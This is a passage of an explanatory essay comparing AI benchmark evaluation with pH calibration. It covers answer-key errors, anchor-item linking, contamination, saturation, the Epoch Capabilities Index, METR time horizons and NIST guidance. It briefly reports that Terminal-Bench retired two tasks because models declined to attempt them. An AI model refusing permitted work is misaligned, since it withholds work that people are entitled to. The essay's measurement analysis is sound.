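Chandra and colleagues also found two problems that did not fully specify their conventions, such as which of two common definitions to use. The key now accepts the conventions that appeared in the agents' answers. This is fair to those agents, but a later model would be marked wrong for choosing another valid convention. The one problem Astra failed asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and the key's solution does not strictly follow the prompt's wording. No agent solved it, so 98% may be close to the highest score that sound answers to every problem would earn.

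### How shared items fix a scale of difficulty

Experts are poor at predicting which problems will be hard for models. Epoch AI once wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades. Models solved all of them within 14 months. Evaluators therefore have to estimate difficulty from results, as educational testers do.

The simplest method is the Rasch model, published in 1960. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes how researchers apply it to AI, with language models in place of students and benchmark questions in place of exam questions. The chance of a correct answer follows the same logistic curve as in the AIME 2025 example:

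P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both measured in logits. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if its ability is one logit above the difficulty, and 88% if it is two logits above.

The predictions depend only on the difference θ − b, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave them unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and analysts choose one for each analysis, for example by setting the average ability of the tested models to 0. With that choice, if one group of models takes a test in 2025 and another takes a new test in 2026, both groups average 0, even if the later models are far better.

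Testers solve this problem with anchor items, which appear on both tests. An anchor's true difficulty is the same each time, so if it seems easier for the second group, that group must be more able. In mean linking, the tester averages the anchors' difficulties on each scale and adds the difference to every result from the second test:

k = mean(b, old scale) − mean(b, new scale)

This corrects the offset but assumes that a logit means the same on both tests, much as a one-buffer calibration assumes the slope. In models that also let the slope vary, the anchors have to determine both the offset and the slope, so they need to differ in difficulty.

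Suppose ten anchors have an average difficulty of 0.5 in 2025 and −0.5 in 2026. Then k is 1.0, and the later models are on average one logit more able. Now suppose the answers to two anchors leaked in between, making those two look 2 logits easier.

| | 2025 scale | 2026 scale, no leak | 2026 scale, two leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight sound anchors | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average of the other two | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
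| Average of all ten | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Shift, k | | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Every 2026 model's estimated ability is now 0.4 logits too high, including that of a model that never saw the leaked answers. The evaluator reports 40% more progress than there was. For an item that a model has a true 50% chance of solving, the linked scale predicts 60%. All the 2026 models move by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change and the error isn't visible in it.

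### Finding the anchors that moved

The usual remedy is to compare the anchors with each other. In the example, eight anchors give a shift of 1.0 and two give 3.0. The median is 1.0, and the two leaked anchors differ from it by 2 logits. The evaluator drops them, links again with the other eight, and gets the correct shift.

Real difficulties are estimates, and a shift has to be large compared with their errors. For N models of about the same ability, the standard error of an item's difficulty is roughly

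SE(b) = 1 / √(N · P(1 − P))

With 100 models in each year, the 2-logit shift is 4.6 times its standard error and is easy to detect. With 20 models in each year, it is only 2.1 times its standard error, which is too little once the evaluator allows for testing ten anchors at once. A school examination may have thousands of candidates, but AI evaluators have only dozens of models, many of them closely related.

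More basically, the comparison only finds anchors that move differently from the rest. If six of the ten leaked, the median would be 3.0 and the four sound anchors would look like the faulty ones. If leaks made all ten easier by the same amount, none would stand out. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the results, so the data would be the same as if the models had become 2 logits better. Testing more models would not help, so the evaluator would need evidence from outside the anchor set, such as fresh items that no model could have seen.

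Recent work on language models has used these methods mostly to compare languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) links English and translated versions of benchmarks. Its anchors are the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages. After linking, it tests whether each remaining item has shifted and limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) chooses anchors among harmful prompts. It discards prompts that models handle safely less than 5% or more than 95% of the time, then compares how models handle each remaining prompt in English and in the other languages.

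The same calculations would work for two dates instead of two languages, but they would have the same weakness. Choosing the most stable items as anchors can't reveal a shift that affects all the items. For example, if models are weaker at everything in Swahili, the results look the same as if every Swahili item were harder.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) estimates the difficulty of a reusable set of anchor items from a panel of models. When a new model is too strong or too weak for that set, it generates items near the model's level and places them on the same scale. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) likewise estimates each item's properties once and then treats them as fixed. Both methods save a great deal of testing, but the fixed values are correct only as long as the items don't leak.

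### What wears out a reference item

Buffer solutions can lose their known pH. An alkaline buffer left open, for example, absorbs carbon dioxide from the air, which forms carbonic acid and lowers the pH. Bottles therefore have an expiry date, and technicians throw away the portion they have used instead of pouring it back. But measuring even a thousand samples of river water doesn't affect the unopened bottles, and because the recipes are public, anyone can mix another litre with the same pH.

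A benchmark item can become less reliable as a reference through use. Each run on a hosted model sends the question to a company that may also be training its next model, and people post discussions and solutions online. A leaked item can't be replaced with a fresh copy, the way a pH buffer can be mixed again from its recipe, because the copy would contain the same leaked question.

Contamination is hard to measure because a model that has memorised an answer usually looks like one that has worked it out. Wrong keys are one of the few ways to tell them apart, since an able model has little reason to give the same wrong answer as the key unless it learned that answer somewhere. Land and Bikel used this to compare reward models, which developers train to judge other models' responses. On the items they had flagged as wrong, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the key 78% of the time, against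 38% for similar models. Its training data included 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets, which overlap with the sources of the benchmarks. That data may have contained the items, or the developers may have tuned the model towards the benchmarks, and its answers alone can't show which.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, which it had published in 2024. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2026) cites flawed tests and leakage into training data. Tests that are too strict lower scores, while leakage raises them, so a score could stay the same even if both faults were large.

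A model's training data can also contain much of what it needs to solve a problem without containing the answer. When Chandra and colleagues cut off web access, Astra's score fell from 98% to 92% and Claude Opus 5.5's stayed at 92%, even though many problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. The models had evidently memorised the formulas. Adamczewski and Bloom describe contamination as a range, from repeating a published solution to combining known results in a new way, as mathematicians do. They argue that fixing the problems, the budget and the harness in advance answers most of the objections to AI companies' announcements of solved problems, but not the objection about contamination.

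Saturation leaves an item's answer key intact, but the item no longer distinguishes between models. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5% when the benchmark came out in July 2025. On the corrected version, GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. The corrections can't explain most of this rise, since they affected at most 19 of the original 50 problems.

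Astra also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. The problem's author, the mathematician Jay Pantone, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. Comparing only final answers can't distinguish these approaches. Models had already solved three Tier 4 problems when the tier was released, but those solutions also relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified.

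Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs from eight benchmarks and found that much of their saturation came from reducing each run to a pass or a fail, rather than from the tasks being too easy. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the ten best agents have clearly different contest scores, but they all tie if a pass means beating the median human, which nearly half of the runs do. In a rerun of Terminal-Bench, models with the same pass rate differed more than tenfold on the quantity that the tests had measured and discarded. Raising the pass mark would only postpone the problem, so Hu recommends partial credit. This works for tasks that produce a speed or a contest score, but not for a mathematics problem with one right answer.

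### What it costs to keep items usable

The most direct protection against leaks is to keep items private. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to part of the rest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Tier 4 was originally split into 28 problems shared with OpenAI, along with their solutions, and 20 held back.

Comparing an OpenAI model's scores on the two parts would be a weak test for leakage. For a model that solves about half the problems, chance alone could produce a gap of 29 points. At a score of 97.6%, there is almost no room for a gap in either direction.

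Keeping a benchmark private also hides its mistakes from people who might report them. FrontierMath came out in November 2024, and Epoch AI published the corrected version 19 months later, after a company with access to the problems had noticed errors. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is public, which made it easier to correct but also easier to leak. Half a year after its release, the maintainers had repaired 28 tasks. For version 4.0, they repaired 19 tasks with faults that users had reported or that they had found in their own runs.

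Rotation replaces the items before each test. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten new research problems in October 2026, brought together thirty expert reviewers for two days to grade the proofs, and then published everything. Grading the 50 solutions took 60 days of expert work, not counting the time spent finding the problems. Rotation makes contamination unlikely, but it leaves no anchor items for comparing scores across batches. An OpenAI model solved 7 of the 10 problems, two more than in the previous batch, but an easier batch could have produced the same improvement. Running an old frozen model on each new batch would help to show whether the models had improved or the problems had become easier.

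Variants take less work to create because they reuse an existing problem. Many TheoPhysEval problems are variants of published calculations, and they can reveal when a model copies the original instead of adapting it. On the black-hole problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the original paper and used its five-dimensional formulas, which are wrong in four dimensions. But each variant needs its own answer and may be harder or easier than the original. A mistake in the original can also spread to every variant, as Land and Bikel found. *PHYRD* (2026), a physics benchmark that its developers plan to keep extending from new research, requires the assumptions, derivations and scoring rules to be checked again with each update.

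Retirement is the last resort, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 documents it unusually well. The release removed 8 of the 74 tasks in version 3.0:

| Reason | Tasks removed | What the task no longer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 2 | Differences between current models |
| Public solutions | 2 | Whether an agent can find a solution by itself |
| Refusals | 2 | Ability, because models decline to attempt it |
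| Unresolved quality or platform problems | 2 | Anything reliable |

Terminal-Bench counts a task as saturated when every model in the latest generation of every family solves it in five attempts out of five. This rule is strict. If ten models each had a 95% chance of solving a task on each attempt, all 50 attempts would succeed only about 8% of the time. A saturated task is useless for ranking models, but it can still serve outside the score as a check on the harness. If a model that always solved it suddenly fails, the harness is the first thing to suspect.

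Removing tasks changes a model's score, lowering it if the tasks were easy and raising it if they were impossible. Claude Opus 5 scored 42.7% on version 3.0 and 53.9% on version 4.0. Even if it had failed all eight of the removed tasks, dropping them would have raised its score only to 47.9%. The rest of the increase must come from the repairs to other tasks, the new resource limits, different run settings or chance. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose by only 2.7 points, so no single correction converts old scores to new ones.

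The maintainers therefore changed the first part of the version number, which means users need to rerun their agents. Rewording an instruction also changes the first part, because agents may respond differently to the new text. Pinning a software package to its current version changes only the third part, and old results remain valid.

The version number also shows whether an update will be expensive. The 22 entries with a listed price on the version 4.0 leaderboard cost about $80,400 in total to run. According to Snorkel AI, a company that contributes tasks, version 4.1 keeps the same 66 tasks and repairs the tests. Only the second part of the number changed, so anyone who kept the recordings from version 4.0 can regrade them without paying to run the models again.

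## Whether AI capability has a scale to calibrate against

The pH on a bottle of buffer comes from a chain of increasingly exact measurements. The difficulty scales that evaluators fit to AI results have no such chain, since an analyst chooses a new zero for each analysis. But a scale can be useful even if it rests partly on agreement, as the pH scale does, so this difference doesn't settle whether anyone can calibrate a claim about capability.

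### From a pH reading back to its source

A result is traceable if an unbroken chain of comparisons, each with a stated uncertainty, connects it to an accepted reference. Buck and colleagues set a target for each step of the pH chain:

| Step | What fixes its value | Expanded uncertainty in pH |
|---|---|---|
| Sample read with a glass electrode | Two buffers | 0.02–0.03 |
| Secondary buffer | Usually a comparison with a primary buffer | 0.004–0.02 |
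| Primary buffer | A Harned cell | 0.004 |

A secondary buffer has a pH uncertainty of 0.004 when the laboratory compares it with a primary buffer made of the same material. The uncertainty is about 0.015 if the materials differ, and 0.02 if the comparison needs a glass electrode.

The Harned cell is a vessel with two electrodes standing in the same buffer. One is platinum with hydrogen gas bubbling over it, and the other is silver coated with silver chloride. The laboratory adds a little chloride, measures the voltage E, and repeats this with at least two other amounts of chloride. A separate run with hydrochloric acid gives the cell's standard voltage, E°. The pH is then

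pH = [(E − E°)/k + log₁₀ m] + log₁₀ γ

Here k is the theoretical slope and m is the amount of chloride per kilogram of water. The laboratory extrapolates the part in square brackets to zero chloride. The last term, γ, converts chloride concentration into activity.

This is a primary method, meaning that scientists can describe its operation completely and state its full uncertainty in SI units. It needs no other pH standard because the laboratory uses the equation to calculate pH from measured voltages, temperature, gas pressure and weights.

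The cell also has no glass bulb or porous plug. If laboratories used only glass electrodes to assign pH values to their buffers, any fault common to all glass electrodes would affect those values, and later checks with glass electrodes would miss it. Checking harnesses with frozen models has the same weakness.

### The part of pH that chemists agreed on

The voltage of a Harned cell depends on hydrogen ions and chloride ions together, and no thermodynamically valid experiment can separate the two. Chemists therefore calculate the chloride term from a formula, the Bates–Guggenheim convention:

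log₁₀ γ = −A√I / (1 + 1.5√I)

I is the ionic strength, a measure of how much charge the dissolved ions carry, and A is a known constant, about 0.51 at 25 °C. The 1.5 stands for the size of the ions. Everyone uses the same value for every buffer, although Buck and colleagues concede that a single size is unlikely to be right for all of them.

For the phosphate buffer, I is 0.1 and the formula gives −0.110. Replacing 1.5 with 1.0 gives −0.123, and replacing it with 2.0 gives −0.099. The values 1.0 and 2.0 correspond to ions of 0.3 and 0.6 nanometres, the range Buck and colleagues consider. The choice therefore changes the pH by about 0.01 in either direction, and they assign the convention an uncertainty of 0.01.

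The targets in the table leave out the uncertainty of 0.01 that comes from the agreement. Including it raises the uncertainty of a primary buffer from 0.004 to about 0.011, so the agreement contributes more uncertainty than the whole experiment. The uncertainty of an ordinary reading rises only from 0.025 to 0.027. Buck and colleagues insist that a pH value stated without the extra 0.01 is not traceable to the SI.

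A scale can support calibration even if it is partly set by convention. The pH scale works because all laboratories use the same formula and theory limits how far that formula can be from the truth. AI evaluators could also agree on a scale, but they would need some way to estimate how far it could be from the truth.

### Where the chain for an AI score breaks

Suppose a company announces that its model is good at mathematical reasoning because it scored 80% on 200 problems. The claim depends on the answer key, the grader, the harness and the score, and an evaluator can quantify most of these.

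| Link | Source of a stated uncertainty | What that uncertainty leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Verified answer | Experts recheck a random sample of the key | Mistakes that the experts share |
| Grader | Its error rates on marked answers | Different error rates on a new model's answers |
| Harness | The spread between repeated runs | Faults that affect every run alike |
| Score | An interval for a defined population of questions | Questions outside that population |
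| Capability claim | No accepted method | Whether the score reflects the ability named |

The score can measure either of two things, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the model always solves the same 160 of 200 problems and always fails the other 40, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%. The estimate of its generalized accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80 ± 5.5%. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy while it remains uncertain whether they differ in generalized accuracy.

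Even the wider interval assumes that the 200 problems are a fair sample. The textbook chapter *Validity*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that benchmark builders often use whatever data is convenient instead of working from a definition of the subject.

Going from the score to "mathematical reasoning" is a different kind of step. Psychologists call such an ability a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly and that a test is supposed to reflect. Construct validity is whether the test does reflect it. The Stanford chapter adopts the psychologist Denny Borsboom's condition that the construct must exist and that differences in it must cause differences in the scores. Its hypothetical example is a coding benchmark made from a tutorial website, where the models that trained on the site score best. The rankings barely change when the test is repeated, and the benchmark passes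 every internal check, but the scores measure how well models remember particular solutions.

*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) proposes that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. An evaluator can directly measure accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions, so a claim about that accuracy needs little more than a sound test. A claim about mathematical reasoning needs much more, such as results on other kinds of problems and expert assessments. More runs or a better grader won't supply that evidence.

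Chemists face a similar step when they go from "this river has a pH of 5.6" to "this river is too acidic for trout". They need biology for that, and calibrating the meter against a buffer doesn't help. But many people want to know the pH itself, whereas few care how a model does on 200 particular problems.

### Reporting performance and nothing more

One response is to drop the capability claim and take 80% to mean only that this model solved 80% of these tasks with these tools, this prompt and this token budget. The advantage is that evaluators then claim only what they have measured. Carro and colleagues' framework covers much of the description this requires. It asks evaluators to specify the system (its version, and whether it has been fine-tuned) and the operating context (access method, settings, tools, budget and hardware).

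The references for such a score are already in use: tasks with verified answers, scripted submissions and human-marked responses. Changing a task or test condition shifts the score, and a version number can record the change.

But the result is hard to use. A chemist could likewise report that a probe gave 80.0 mV in a sample, which would be correct but of no interest to anyone with a different probe. A strict version of the view also gives no reason to expect the model to do well on problem 201, and the record of progress stops when a benchmark saturates.

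A defender can answer that many decisions need only a narrow claim. A firm that wants to automate its own invoices can test on a random sample of them, and it then cares about generalized accuracy. NIST's draft AI 200-2 partly follows this approach. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. For a claim this narrow, the chain can be complete, at least until the firm's invoices change. But such a claim doesn't show whether models in general are becoming more capable.

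### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats capability as a hidden quantity that many benchmarks reflect. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the formula that connects them, which is the logistic curve from educational testing with a slope for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI estimates all three together. Models tested on several benchmarks connect the easy benchmarks to the hard ones, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

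A benchmark's slope matters as well as its difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but a model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. *A benchmark is a sensor* attributes this kind of difference to how much the questions vary in difficulty. A benchmark whose questions are about equally hard is very sensitive over a narrow range, while one with more varied questions is less sensitive over a wider range. On ARC-AGI's curve, an error of two percentage points corresponds to 0.4 ECI points when the score is near 50% and 2 ECI points when it is near 95%. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

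The fitted scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores define the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water once defined the Celsius scale. They have no uncertainty by definition, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

The best argument for the index resembles the argument for pH. Nobody can observe capability directly, or the activity of hydrogen ions alone, but a shared convention still lets laboratories compare pH results. The index also has uses that a single benchmark doesn't. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the index, uses the common scale to make simple forecasts and to look for sudden accelerations in progress.

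The anchor models, though, are much weaker references than buffers. Both are hosted, so nobody can run them on a new benchmark once their providers withdraw them. Other models' values can also change without any new measurement of those models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that each update refits all the data together and that the anchor values may be revisited.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* objects that modelling assumptions dictate the intervals on the scale, and a little algebra bears this out. If we replace the ECI score C with H = 2^(C/5) and rewrite the formula in terms of H, every model keeps exactly the same expected score on every benchmark. The steps from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150 are equal on the ECI, but on the new scale the later step is 256 times as large. Benchmark scores can't show which spacing is right, so Epoch AI's statement that equal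 jumps should "in theory" be equally impressive depends on the choice of curve.

Chemists also chose to put acidity on a logarithmic scale. But pH converts back to an activity that appears in other laws of chemistry, and the convention adds an uncertainty of about 0.01 pH units. Nobody has a comparable theory of capability that would limit the effect of choosing a different curve or a different set of 41 benchmarks.

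The scores also cannot establish that there is one general capability to measure. The Stanford chapter shows that if results on two mathematics tests and two coding tests all rise together, the cause could be a single general ability or two separate abilities that tend to go together. Both explanations can fit the data equally well.

AI researchers can alter a model's training and see what happens, which psychologists mostly can't do with people. If extra training in mathematics also improved coding, that would be evidence for a general ability, although the training might have taught some coding directly. The chapter notes that clean experiments of this sort are rare. For now, the index is a useful summary of many results, and its ranking of models is more trustworthy than the distances between them.

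### Human working time as a unit

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, borrows its unit from outside AI, because it measures length in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that for most tasks METR pays skilled professionals to do the work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

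P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log t_h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, t_h is the horizon and β is the steepness of the curve.

This approach comes closest of the three to the independence of the Harned cell. A task's value is how long people take to do it, so no AI model needs to take part. If a model memorises a four-hour task, the task still takes a person four hours. METR can add a new task to the scale by timing people on it, even if every older model has disappeared. Hours are also easier for readers to understand than ECI points.

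The reference here is a task with a measured human time. That time is easily traceable to the SI, but it is only a rough guide to the quantity of interest, which is the task's difficulty for an AI model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. By contrast, two buffers of the same pH would give nearly the same voltage. NIST also compared 22 models on a set of hard science questions and found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

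Even on average, task difficulty does not rise steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming a linear relation. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to linear elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This resembles the response of a nonlinear electrode, and Fithian's curve corrects for it.

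The human times are themselves uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried that uncertainty through METR's analysis:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Allow for uncertainty in each human time | Intervals for the horizons widen by 14% |
| Count people's failed attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Make all the times wrong by as much as people differ from each other | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 either way |
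| Any variation tested | The time in which horizons double changes by less than 10% |

With a factor of 2.3, a reported horizon of 5 hours could mean anything from 2.2 to 11.5 hours. The doubling time stays the same because multiplying every horizon by the same number adds a constant to its logarithm. In pH terms, this is an offset error that leaves the slope correct. ErnestScribbler names one bias that could affect the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, the times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks. Checking this would require METR's data.

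Comparisons between models are also more reliable than single values. According to a reply quoted in *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, the intervals are indeed large, but most of their width comes from the task suite. All the models are tested on the same suite, so much of that error cancels in comparisons between them.

Changing the task suite changes the estimates. When METR introduced version 1.1, it attributed most of the change in its estimates to the new tasks and random noise, and a relatively small part to the new harness. The roughly 230 tasks belong to only about 80 families of similar tasks, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

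Models are also nearing the top of the scale. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. Adding longer tasks is expensive, because timing five experts on a 100-hour task takes at least 500 hours of expert work.

METR extended its time horizon measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer, and tasks that call for judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them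 useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human hours measured on coding tasks evidently don't carry over to such work, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

Two independent methods of measuring pH should agree, and it would be reassuring if the time horizon and the ECI did too. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* questions how much this proves. Both measures showed progress speeding up in 2024, but models and benchmarks develop together, so the same artefact could have produced both accelerations. Although METR's human times don't depend on AI models, its choice of tasks isn't independent of what developers train their models to do.

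### What measurement bodies ask for

The typical values that Buck and colleagues list for primary pH buffers come from NIST certificates. For AI evaluation, NIST has so far concentrated on methods. In January 2026 it released a draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility are only beginning to emerge. The draft covers defining the objective, selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation and reporting the results.

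Writing for the NIST centre that produced the draft, Keller, Steed and Bergman say more bluntly in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they have measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. Their list of open questions includes construct validity, uncertainty and ways of combining different evaluations, but not traceability. It makes sense to work on these first, because a chain of comparisons needs a defined quantity at its end.

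Methods for stating the uncertainty of a whole assessment are also unfinished. In its report on a pilot programme called ARIA, NIST says it is still developing ways to capture measurement uncertainty and carry it through the calculation.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the most detailed advice on constructs. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and it builds on NIST's draft. It tells evaluators to define the construct before they start, state what the definition excludes, measure any components separately, justify the choice of tasks and check automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. But it does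 not cover how to interpret results, which is where the chain for a capability claim breaks.

Some developers have to evaluate their models before that gap closes. The network notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, meaning that their results carry over to real conditions. According to Keller and colleagues, how far results carry over is an open research question.
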